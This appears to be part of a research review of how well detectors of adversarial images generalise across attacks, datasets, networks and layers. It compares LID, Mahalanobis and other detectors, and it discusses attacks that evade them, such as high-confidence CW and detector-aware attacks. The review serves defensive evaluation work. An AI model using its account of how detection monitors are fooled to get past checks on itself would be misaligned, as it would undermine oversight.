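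This detector uses losses rather than activations. It makes 1,750 copies of the network, each with small random changes to the weights, and records the loss on every input under each copy. The loss measures how far a copy's answer is from the original network's, so the method needs no correct labels for the inputs it tests. If an image relies on the same internal mechanisms as ordinary images, its loss should rise and fall with theirs from copy to copy. The detector flags images whose losses vary independently of the losses on a trusted set.

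The four scores come from a version of the detector that scores all the test inputs together. It places inputs with correlated losses close together on a map, then measures how far each one lies from its ten nearest trusted images. The paper attributes part of this version's advantage to anomalous inputs sharing internal mechanisms, which makes them cluster. A test set full of PGD images provides such a cluster, but an operator who receives one attack per thousand inputs would have far fewer attacks to form one. For backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a network during training, the best version that scores inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 on a 0-to-1 measure of effectiveness, compared with 0.97 for the version that scores them together. The paper gives no such comparison for adversarial examples and lists no size limits alongside the four scores. It calls this evidence preliminary.

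### Training on PGD and testing on other attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, ran a larger benchmark that also tests attacks missing from the detector's training data. They worked with CLIP-type models, which turn an image and a piece of text into two vectors and measure their similarity. To classify an image, such a model compares it with phrases like "a photo of a ship" and picks the best match. The attacker alters the image until a wrong phrase matches best.

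The detector compares the same image vector with 70 general prompts about categories such as animals, vehicles and food. It condenses the results into 43 numbers, which describe how the similarities spread over the categories, how far they differ from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a score. On CIFAR-10, one such detector caught 93% of PGD images at a false alarm rate of 5%. When it used little more than the summaries of each category, it caught 74%.

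In the standard test, each attack had its own detector, trained on that attack. Over three datasets, three models and five attacks, AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. In the cross-attack test, the detector trained only on PGD and then faced the other four attacks, and AUROC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. These ranges look almost the same, but the averages for each attack over the nine combinations of dataset and model differ more:

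| Attack in the test | Detector trained on that attack | Detector trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM (a relative of PGD whose steps build up momentum) | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow (bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly) | 0.996 | 0.928 |

Flow was the easiest attack to detect for a detector trained on it, and the hardest for one trained on PGD. The share of pairs in which a clean image outscores a Flow image rises from 0.4% with the first detector to 7.2% with the second. Detection drops least for AutoAttack, as expected, since two of its four components are versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, one of the three datasets, the researchers replaced the usual AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative substitute, so the PGD-trained detector had trained on a similar kind of attack.

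Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector does not depend exclusively on by-products of PGD. The figures support this, since 0.928 is far above chance, but they also suggest that some of what the detector learned was specific to PGD and related attacks. The detector did worse against attacks designed to account for it. In a separate comparison using such attacks, its mean AUROC over PGD, CW and Flow was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs.

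The dataset can matter as much as the attack. The same benchmark includes a simple detector that uses only the model's confidence in its chosen class. Against CW, with the same attack settings and the same three types of model, this detector scored 0.66 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10, 0.58 to 0.74 on STL-10, and at least 0.988 on Tiny-ImageNet. It beat the trained detector in 6 of 15 combinations of model and attack on Tiny-ImageNet, and in none on the other two datasets. Someone who tested only on Tiny-ImageNet could reasonably doubt that the 43 features were worth using.

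### How the list of attacks decides the score

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested several older detectors on 13 kinds of alteration, some much less standard than PGD. A detector that always gave the same answer would score 50% on a balanced test set. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the class averages, had the following accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

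| Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 91.3% |
| Square Attack | 89.2% |
| Adversarial patch | 86.4% |
| Small shifts and rotations | 78.1% |
| FGSM | 73.8% |
| CW | 73.6% |
| AutoAttack | 68.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 68.3% |
| One perturbation shared by all images | 66.4% |
| Pixel flips | 51.7% |
| Semantic rotation | 50.3% |
| Frequency changes | 49.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 49.8% |

The average is 69%. For the same detector on the same network, it would have been 89% over only the first three alterations and 50% over only the last three. The gap between PGD and Auto-PGD makes it especially hard to generalise from a PGD score. Auto-PGD is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, and that change, together with any other differences in settings, lowers the detector's score by 23 percentage points.

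The score also depends on the network. Kaul and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and detection rate, for six attacks on two networks. For PGD, the Mahalanobis detector's F1 falls from 0.91 on ResNet-18 to 0.65 on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Its F1 on the transformer is between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks. If half the images in the test are adversarial, a detector that flags every image gets 0.67, so these scores are no evidence that the detector can tell attacks from clean images on that network.

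Kaul and colleagues built a detector that looks for a mismatch between two descriptions of an image, one from the network's activations and the other from its pixels after irregular rounding. Its accuracy was above 95% for 12 of the 13 alterations and 86% for blur. They say accuracy was lower for blur because it distorts both descriptions in similar ways. The list of alterations is broad by the standards of this literature, and a shorter one could easily have left out blur, which exposes a weakness specific to this method.

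Whether activations add anything to the network's confidence also depends on the attacks. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far read earlier work as showing that intermediate activations carry useful information beyond final confidence. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compared the two directly on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Their own detector, MACS, estimates from each of several layers which class the image seems to belong to. It then compares this sequence of estimates with the typical sequence for the class that the network finally chose. MACS uses no attacked images in training. They also ran the Mahalanobis detector twice, training it on the attack in the test and then on the other three attacks. They counted only attacks that changed a correct answer, and for a network called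 VGG16 the AUROCs were:

| Detector | BIM | PGD | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MACS | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis, trained on the tested attack | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis, trained on the other three | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

On a benchmark of only CW and DeepFool, plain confidence would outperform every activation-based detector in this table, because with these settings both attacks stop when the wrong class is barely ahead. On a benchmark of only BIM and PGD, confidence would perform at chance level and activations would do much better. Whether activations add something beyond confidence on this network therefore depends on the attack, even though both benchmarks would use well-known attacks and correct measurements.

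The Mahalanobis results are harder to explain. Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that a few FGSM samples were enough for this detector to catch CW as well. In this benchmark, its AUROC for CW was only 0.65 even when its training data included CW samples, and barely above chance when it didn't. The detector also did much better on PGD than on BIM, although the two attacks are nearly the same algorithm. On a vision transformer the gap was almost as large, with 0.98 for PGD and 0.86 for BIM. Capelli and colleagues attribute this to the detector's dependence on its training examples. That may be part of the reason, but dependence on examples from other attacks cannot fully explain the low CW score when the detector was trained on CW samples.

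### The detector of Metzen and colleagues

The question of transfer between attacks dates to 2017, when Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the detector on 45,000 ordinary images and one attacked copy of each. Against FGSM and the iterative attacks, it worked best when attached to a middle layer. The features there are already fairly abstract but keep the image's full spatial resolution, so the detector can locate anomalies in the image.

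The $L_\infty$ attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1 to 4 steps out of 255, which people could not see. The detector's accuracy on a balanced test set was still above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. Attacks that lowered the classifier's accuracy more were generally easier to detect, although DeepFool was harder to detect than FGSM for a similar drop in accuracy.

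In a fixed-attack benchmark, a high score on new images shows that the activations contain a usable signal for detecting one attack, with the settings, network and dataset tested. That was worth knowing in 2017, when it was an open question whether such small changes were regular enough to detect at all. Metzen and colleagues offer an explanation. Many possible alterations to an image would usually fool the classifier, and if the attack algorithm selects among them in a consistent way, a detector can learn the pattern. On this explanation, whether the detector works on a different attack depends mainly on whether that attack produces similar alterations.

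The transfer results fit this account well. Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten classes from ImageNet, with 10,000 training images and VGG16 as the classifier. They trained one detector per attack and tested each on all five attacks. The entries are accuracies, and 0.50 is chance:

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative ($L_\infty$) | Iterative ($L_2$) | DeepFool ($L_2$) | DeepFool ($L_\infty$) |
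|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative ($L_\infty$) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative ($L_2$) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool ($L_2$) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool ($L_\infty$) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

How well a detector transfers between two attacks depends on which one it was trained on. A detector trained on FGSM scores 0.89 on FGSM but only 0.61 on the $L_2$ version of DeepFool, while a detector trained on that version of DeepFool still scores 0.84 on FGSM. The test set had only 500 images and their copies, but the resulting standard error of one or two percentage points is too small to explain the gap between 0.61 and 0.84. The norm also matters. A detector trained on the $L_2$ iterative attack scores 0.90 on that attack and 0.61 on its $L_\infty$ counterpart, even though both attacks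 follow the same gradients.

Metzen and colleagues say that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks, while detectors trained on the iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool, the reverse of the ImageNet pattern. Part of the reason may be that the DeepFool detectors on CIFAR-10 took their input from a later layer than the others, whereas all the ImageNet detectors used the same layer. The researchers also capped the size of DeepFool's changes on ImageNet. Because the two experiments differed in several ways, they cannot show which attack is better to train on.

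The size of the change has a more consistent effect. On both datasets, detectors trained on small changes worked well on larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large changes mostly failed on smaller ones. A detector trained only on large changes can rely on a crude rule that misses small ones.

There was one exception on ImageNet, where a detector trained on the $L_2$ iterative attack with the smallest size limit never did better than chance. A detector trained on changes up to three times as large recognised the small ones with 78% accuracy, so the small changes did leave a usable trace that the first detector had not learned to find. A low score in these benchmarks may therefore only mean that a particular detector, with its particular training, missed the signal, whereas a high score on new images proves that a signal exists.

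Metzen and colleagues also used an attack that followed the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. The original detector's accuracy fell close to chance, and the classifier labeled fewer than 30% of images correctly. A detector retrained against such attacks kept its accuracy above 70%. Other researchers later re-tested the detector with stronger attacks.

### Lopsided transfer in a later detector

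Three years later, *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) found an even more lopsided pattern with a simpler detector. The detector was a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, trained on the values of 64 neurons picked at random from those that respond differently to normal and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, transfer between the $L_\infty$ attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD gave an AUROC of 1.00 for every pair. When the detector was trained on all three and tested on the $L_2$ attacks, DeepFool and CW, AUROC dropped to 0.54. Training on the $L_2$ attacks and testing on the $L_\infty$ attacks gave 0.95.

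Eniser and colleagues interpret this to mean that strong attacks prepare a detector for weak ones, but the attack settings suggest a simpler explanation. Their $L_\infty$ attacks could change each pixel value by 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about 76 steps out of 255, or 19 times the largest limit that Metzen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. A change that large is easy to see, so it is not very surprising that 64 neurons are enough to detect it. DeepFool and CW search for the smallest change that works. The drop to 0.54 could therefore be the same failure to generalize from large changes to small ones that appeared in 2017, with the difference between norms mattering less. The experiment changes the size and the norm together, so it cannot separate their effects.

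For the same reason, the perfect transfer within the $L_\infty$ family is weaker evidence than it seems. The three attacks all follow the sign of the gradient and share the same very large perturbation limit, so testing on all three is close to testing one attack three times.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of images in the test. When Eniser and colleagues trained and tested a detector on all six of their attacks together on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95%, but it flagged 34% of the ordinary images. The test set held about 26,600 adversarial images and only 3,600 ordinary ones, so flagging every image would have given an accuracy of 88%. They report the false alarm rate in the same table, but someone who compares detectors by accuracy alone would miss the problem.

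### Detectors that see no attacks in training

Training examples strongly influence a detector's results. Training on ordinary images alone might avoid this problem, but the evidence is mixed. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) fitted one set of models to the range of activations that ordinary images produce in each layer, and another to how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next. It tested the combined detector on 11 attacks and 13 networks. The attacks included FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, and also lighting changes and black spots that imitate dirt on a lens. The detector caught over 90% of attacked images in most cases and all of them in many.

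The models of activation ranges were more useful for most $L_\infty$ attacks, which change many pixels slightly, while the models of links between layers were more useful for most $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels a lot. Ma and colleagues needed both sets of models to do well across all the attacks, and the rival detectors they tested did very well on some attacks and poorly on others. This is evidence that the attacks do not all leave the same trace in the activations, or at least not one that these models could detect.

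With 100 adversarial images per attack and network, even a perfect detection rate is consistent with a miss rate of about 3%. False alarms were around 4% or lower on the small-image datasets but ranged from 7% to 16% on ImageNet, enough to outnumber the correct flags where attacks are rare. Although the detector was built without using any attacks, the researchers by default reused the settings of the gradient-based attacks from *Feature Squeezing*. The two benchmarks therefore provide less independent evidence than their separate results tables suggest.

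Box monitors, which flag an input when its activations leave the range recorded for the predicted class, gave the opposite result. In a 2021 test, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar used attacks from a public library to alter 100 MNIST digits and fool an ordinary classifier. Most of the attacks that fooled the classifier also passed the monitor, although they were not designed to evade it.

The monitor was not built to detect adversarial examples. The test used one box per class, the smallest that holds all of that class's training activations, and most attacks still landed inside it. Using two or three smaller boxes per class made the monitor reject more of the adversarial digits, and widening the boxes made it accept more.

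Both detectors were trained only on ordinary images and tested on standard attacks on MNIST, where *NIC* reports a detection rate of 100% for every attack. The box detector probably did worse because a box records only the highest and lowest value of each neuron separately. An attack can therefore shift many neurons at once, in a combination that no ordinary digit produces, and still keep each neuron within its range. Ma and colleagues' models describe how the values in a layer occur together and how one layer follows from another, so fewer such combinations can pass. If this explanation is right, the attacked digits that passed the boxes did have unusual activations, but the monitor was too coarse to detect them.

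## Controlled comparisons that change one thing at a time

Benchmarks often change several things at once, as Eniser and colleagues did with the norm and size of their attacks. A controlled comparison varies one factor and keeps everything else fixed. The factor could be how confident the attack makes the classifier in its wrong answer, which classifier the attacker targets, which layer the detector reads, or whether the alteration comes from an attack or from random noise of the same size. If the score then changes, that factor is responsible, at least in that set-up. A list of scores for different attacks cannot isolate the cause in this way. However, a controlled comparison covers only the values that the experimenter tries, and in most of the experiments below the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

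### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The clearest example involves a score called local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a different team from the one behind *NIC*, used it to describe the neighbourhood of an input's activations. The idea comes from how volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2 on a line, by 4 in a plane and by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. One can therefore estimate the dimension of the data around a point from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Let $r_i(x)$ be the distance from the activations of $x$ to those of its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of ordinary images. With $k$ neighbours, the estimate is

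$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)} + \cdots + \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}.$$

If an input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the LID is about 12.5, because the neighbours are all at similar distances and none is closer than 3.4.

Ma and colleagues expect the activations of ordinary images to lie near surfaces of fairly low dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it probably pushes the image slightly off its surface. There, its neighbours come from more than one surface and together span more dimensions, so the LID should rise. Simpler measures can miss this change. In their illustration, an adversarial point and a normal point have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to them, but their LIDs are 4.36 and 1.53.

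The LID detector computes the LID at every layer, using 100 ordinary images for comparison. A logistic regression trained on attacked images then combines the values. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.99 for Carlini-Wagner (CW) images and 0.82 for FGSM images.

### Raising the attack's confidence

Those CW images had the lowest confidence setting, $\kappa = 0$, where the attack stops as soon as the wrong class is ahead. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised $\kappa$ in steps to 40, using the same network and detector code. They retrained the detector at every step on the same attack with the same $\kappa$, which gives the detector an advantage that no operator would have. They also tested EAD, a relative of CW that additionally penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The CIFAR-10 results were:

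| $\kappa$ | CW: AUROC | CW: detection rate | EAD: AUROC | EAD: detection rate | CW: detection rate after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 0.82 | 43% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 0.92 | 60% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.87 | 47% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.83 | 44% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 0.83 | 41% | 42% |

For CW, nearly all of the drop happens by $\kappa = 20$, and the differences after that are within sampling error. The detector had trained on each setting, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the drop. A higher $\kappa$ also requires a larger change to the input, but this is unlikely to explain the drop because Metzen and colleagues found that larger changes were usually easier to detect. The LID signal itself seems to be weaker when the classifier is more confident in the wrong answer.

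The detection rates may understate how well the detector works. By default, it trains on two harmless images, one clean and one noisy, for every attacked image, which makes logistic regression less likely to flag an image. Lu and colleagues do not report false alarm rates alongside the detection rates. However, AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell.

With EAD, the detector misses more than half of the adversarial images even at the lowest confidence setting. The result also depends on which of its successful images EAD keeps, a detail that few benchmarks would mention. The table shows the version that keeps the image with the smallest combined distortion. If the attacker instead keeps the one with the smallest sum of absolute changes, the detection rate at $\kappa = 0$ rises from 43% to 65%.

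The last column gives results for a detector that Lu and colleagues trained on all five settings together. They used five times as many attacked images, but detection at $\kappa = 0$ fell from 89% to 45% and did not improve much at any other setting, which they call surprising. One possible reason is that logistic regression gives each layer's LID a single weight, and the weights that suit barely successful attacks may not suit confident ones. Training a more flexible classifier on the same LID values would test this.

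Results for the basic iterative method are evidence against the idea that LID detects near-ties. The idea is plausible because at $\kappa = 0$ the image lies between two classes and could easily have neighbours from both, while at $\kappa = 40$ most of its neighbours may belong to the wrong class. But Ma and colleagues ran the basic iterative method in two versions, one that stops when the label flips and one that always takes 50 steps. The LID detector's AUROC was 0.83 for the version that stops early and almost 1.00 for the version that continues, although the second should produce more confident mistakes.

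Both results could be true if LID is high for images where the network's top two classes nearly tie, and also for images pushed further into the wrong class than any ordinary member of that class. CW looks for the smallest change that gives the wrong class the required lead, so its confident images might land among ordinary ones. The MNIST results loosely fit this explanation. CW detection falls from 59% at $\kappa = 0$ to 31% at $\kappa = 30$, then recovers to 49% at $\kappa = 40$. Comparing attacked and ordinary images whose top class has the same lead could test the explanation.

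Another detector in the same study shows an even sharper effect. It was trained on FGSM images and measures how much the network's output varies when half of its units are randomly switched off. Its AUROC was 0.82 for the iterative attack that stops early and 0.03 for the one that takes 50 steps, though the attacks differ only in when they stop. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the detector nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones.

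### Random noise of the same size

A detector that flags attacked images may flag any altered image. The standard control is to add random noise of the same size to the same images and see whether the detector flags the noisy images too. This also exposes some detectors that rely on dataset artefacts, such as those that react to any change in MNIST's normally constant border pixels. Tests on language models use matched clean runs for a similar purpose.

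Ma and colleagues built this control into their detector. For every attacked image, they made a noisy copy with a change of the same size, and they trained the detector to treat the copy as harmless. At the network's last layer, noisy CIFAR-10 images had almost the same LIDs as clean ones, while CW images had much higher LIDs. LID therefore does not react to just any small change.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, ran a more recent version of this test, with a detector fitted only to ordinary images. One part of it tries to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer and looks for large errors. The other part checks whether the network's answer is unusually unstable when the image changes slightly. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector gave the following results:

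| Alteration | Limit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8/255 | 4.5% |
| Random noise | 32/255 | 17.5% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 85% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 89% |
| CW | 8/255 | 90% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 99% |

Perturbations within the same limit can differ in size. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 8/255, giving an $L_2$ norm of about 1.7, while uniform noise within that limit has a norm of only about 1.0. Size is still a poor explanation for the gap in flag rates, because noise with four times the limit was flagged far less often than any of the attacks.

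The two groups also differ in whether the network's answer changed. Yun and colleagues kept only noisy images that left the answer unchanged, whereas most of the attacks produced a wrong answer. The detector might therefore be responding to wrong answers and not to anything specific to attacks. Their figures imply that it flagged 77% of the failed FGSM attacks, which the classifier got right, and 88% of the successful ones. The classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 25.75%, and 90.80% of the attacked images were either classified correctly or flagged, so 65.05% were both misclassified and flagged. The detector flagged 84.84% of all FGSM images, so the remaining 19.79% were flagged although the classifier got them right. For CW, the same calculation gives 88% of failed attacks and 93% of successful ones.

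This detector flags most failed attacks but hardly any random noise within the same limit, so it cannot be responding only to wrong answers. It may be responding to the pattern that gradient-based attacks leave, or to activations that have moved towards another class without quite reaching it.

Adversarial images made for one network and then tested on another help separate these two explanations, because they carry the attack's pattern but may have little effect on the new network. When Lu and colleagues tested the LID detector this way on CIFAR-10, the target network correctly classified 96% of the CW images made with $\kappa = 0$, and the detector flagged only 1%. LID seems to respond more to an attack's effect on the network than to its pattern. On MNIST, detection was much less closely related to whether the images fooled the network. The detector flagged 26% of the transferred images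 at $\kappa = 0$, when about 1% fooled the network, and 36% at $\kappa = 40$, when about 95% did.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual test by altering images so heavily that people would struggle to recognise them, while keeping the network's answer correct. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images, while detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none. The Mahalanobis detector evidently reacts to unfamiliar activations whether or not the network's answer is wrong.

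Borji also describes a more careful way to match noise to an attack. The method draws random noise for each image, rescales it to the exact $L_2$ size of that image's adversarial change, adds it to the image and clips pixel values outside the valid range. Borji used this control to study how recognisable the images were, but it would work just as well for testing detectors. Clipping removes part of the noise, which makes the match only approximate for very large changes but has little effect for the small changes in standard attacks.

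The gap between attacks and noise also appears in object detection. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026), a detector that reads a network's specially coded outputs had an AUROC close to 0.5 for weak random disturbances. For three of the four attack types, its AUROC reached 1.00 at attack strengths of 4 or more. The exception was an attack that makes objects vanish, which became slightly harder to detect beyond strength 4 because the network classified the objects as background with more confidence. LID also had more trouble detecting confident mistakes.

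However, random noise is only one kind of harmless change. Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of images with severe Gaussian noise, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Someone who tested only one kind of change could conclude that the detector ignores harmless alterations, if they chose mild noise, or that it detects image damage, if they chose pixelation.

### Changing the attack or its strength

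Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the classifier and the type of detector fixed and changed the attack. Their detector uses the frequencies in the network's feature maps, which are activations arranged as images. On CIFAR-10, with logistic regression as the final step, it missed 2% of AutoAttack images, 46% of DeepFool images and 47% of CW images. All three attacks fooled the undefended classifier every time. The detector's F1 score for DeepFool was 0.54. If the test set was balanced, the detector flagged about 45% of clean images and 54% of attacked ones, which is barely better than guessing.

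Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255 makes unrealistically large changes to images. The size of the changes probably explains part of the gap, since DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They therefore repeated AutoAttack with other limits. Even at its best limit, it was worse than other existing attacks at fooling the classifier without being detected. How an attack searches seems to matter as well as how much it changes the image.

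They also compared two detectors of the same design, one that reads feature maps and one that reads only pixels. For AutoAttack on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the pixel version missed 29% of attacks and the feature-map version missed none. This is good evidence that activations can make an attack much easier to detect. The test set seems to have held about 300 attacked images, so the feature-map version's true miss rate could be around 1%. The feature maps did not help for DeepFool and CW.

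Yun and colleagues varied the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 for four attacks. As the limit grew, the part of their detector that reconstructs activations generally improved, while the part that tests the answer's stability often got worse. The combined score changed more smoothly than either part's score. A single AUROC at one attack strength would not have shown that the two parts often respond in opposite ways.

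### Standard and robust classifiers

The classifier can affect detection even more than the attack does. In an exploratory image experiment by EleutherAI, a Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, which is trained so that small changes to an image seldom alter its classification, the detector did no better than chance.

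The team also tried a method that estimates how much the output would change if parts of the activations took their average values. Its accuracy depended heavily on the layer for the standard classifier and was slightly better than chance at most layers for the robust one. The team did not test whether an attacker could evade either detector. EleutherAI's short summary of the project describes adversarial examples in image classifiers as relatively easy to detect, which is true only of the standard classifier.

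There are several possible reasons for the failure on the robust classifier:

- The attack may have moved the robust network's activations less, leaving little to detect.
- Fewer attacks may have succeeded. If the test counted failed attacks as adversarial, many of the images that the detector was supposed to flag had done no harm.
- The successful attacks may have added real features of the wrong class, making their activations look like those of ordinary images in that class.
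- The Mahalanobis distance may be a poor description of normal activations in that particular network. The robust classifier, Carmon2019Unlabeled, also trained on extra unlabelled images, so robustness was not necessarily the only difference.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, provide evidence that attacks move activations less in networks trained on attacked images. They trained 48 small networks on MNIST, three normally and 45 on attacked images. They then measured how far attacks moved the activations of the second-to-last layer, relative to the typical distance between clean images in the same network. In all 45 comparisons, the average movement in the network trained on attacks was no larger than in the undefended networks.

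However, an attack can succeed nearly as often while moving the activations less. Under the strongest FGSM attack, the undefended networks lost 86 percentage points of accuracy and their activations moved by 0.41. Networks trained on a different, milder attack still lost 72 points, but their activations moved by only 0.30. These were small networks facing single-step attacks, and Ismalej and colleagues did not run a detector, so the result supports the first explanation but does not confirm it for EleutherAI's classifier.

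At least one other detector still flags most successful attacks on robust classifiers. Yun and colleagues tested theirs on three classifiers trained on attacks, which kept 7%, 13% and 56% accuracy under an attack that also tried to evade the detector. The detector flagged 76%, 71% and 62% of the successful attacks respectively, calculated from their totals, so detection got somewhat worse as robustness increased. On the most robust classifier, it also flagged 82% of the failed attacks, so including those would have made its detection rate look better.

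A test that separated the explanations would use the same architecture and training images for both classifiers, count only successful attacks, and strengthen the attack on the robust classifier until it succeeded as often as on the standard one. If detection recovered, the low success rate or small activation movements would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If detection stayed at chance even when the activations moved as far as in the standard network, the attacked images would probably look like ordinary members of the wrong class, at least to that detector.

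### Where in the network the signal arises

Comparing layers within one network can show where an attack starts to look unusual. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID could not usefully detect CW images when measured at the convolutional layers, which process local patches of the image. It started to work at the fully connected layers near the end and worked best at the final softmax layer.

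In an exploratory experiment, an iterative version of FGSM made a CLIP-based classifier of fruit and vegetables label a lemon as a tomato. Readings from probes trained to recognise "sphere" did not change in the first and middle layers but rose in the last layer, where readings for "ovaloid" fell. When the attack changed the label from lemon to banana, the reading for "yellow", which describes both fruits, did not change at any layer. The attack seemed to alter only the concepts necessary to change the label, and only late in the network.

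This suggests flagging images on which early and late probes disagree, though the experiment did not measure how accurate such a detector would be. Even without an attack, the probes recognised "sphere" better in later layers, so an early probe's reading may have stayed steady only because that probe was insensitive.

Yun and colleagues measured the growth of the change more directly. They compared each clean image $x$ with its altered copy $x'$ and calculated the squared difference in activations at layer $k$, divided by the number of activations $D_k$:

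$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation vector and $\varepsilon_A$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $A_k$ measures how much the difference grows from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 88% of attacked images had at least one unusually large jump, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total.

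The figure for harmless changes is low partly because Yun and colleagues used the same kinds of change (cropping, flipping and random noise) to decide what counted as unusually large. Cropping and flipping also alter far more of the image than an attack does, so the difference starts large and has less room to grow. Random noise is therefore the fairest comparison.

The location of the largest jump depends on both the data and the network. It most often came at the final step to the logits on CIFAR-10 and between the last two main stages on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it came between the last two main stages for ResNets but at the first stage for VGG networks. This variation may be another reason earlier studies disagreed about the best layer.

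The best layer for a detector can be different again, because a detector has no clean copy of the image to compare with. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that process both images and text. It translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses attacked images to choose which features to watch. On an attack it had not trained on, the detector worked well at the first block of the image encoder and caught progressively fewer attacks at deeper layers. Adding a later layer, where image information passes to the language model, still helped, and a combination of three layers did best. An early layer may preserve more of the alteration's fine pattern, while a later one may show more of its effect on the answer. The better layer would then depend on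 which of these the detector has learned to recognise.

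## Independent re-tests with stronger and detector-aware attacks

In many of the tests described so far, the detector's developers also chose the attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject against one strong attack, CW, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first used it to fool the classifier, without trying to evade the detectors. By their count, six of the ten detectors were much less effective against this attack than people had believed. Some of the original papers had relied on weaker attacks, such as FGSM and JSMA, an older attack that changes a small number of pixels.

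| Detector | Simpler attacks | CW on MNIST | CW on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained on attacked images | nearly 100% | 98% and 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false alarms |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector | 99% | not tested | 81%, with 28% false alarms |
| Hidden-layer principal components (first stage) | 80%, with no false alarms | 62%, with 37% false alarms | 56%, with 40% false alarms |
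| Kernel density | no figure | works | fails |
| Dropout | 96%, with under 1% false alarms | 75% | 95% |

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the ten detectors because the developers had not released their code. Errors in the rebuilding could explain low scores, but several of the rebuilt detectors did very well on the simpler attacks, which suggests that the copies were accurate.

### Faint signals and false alarms

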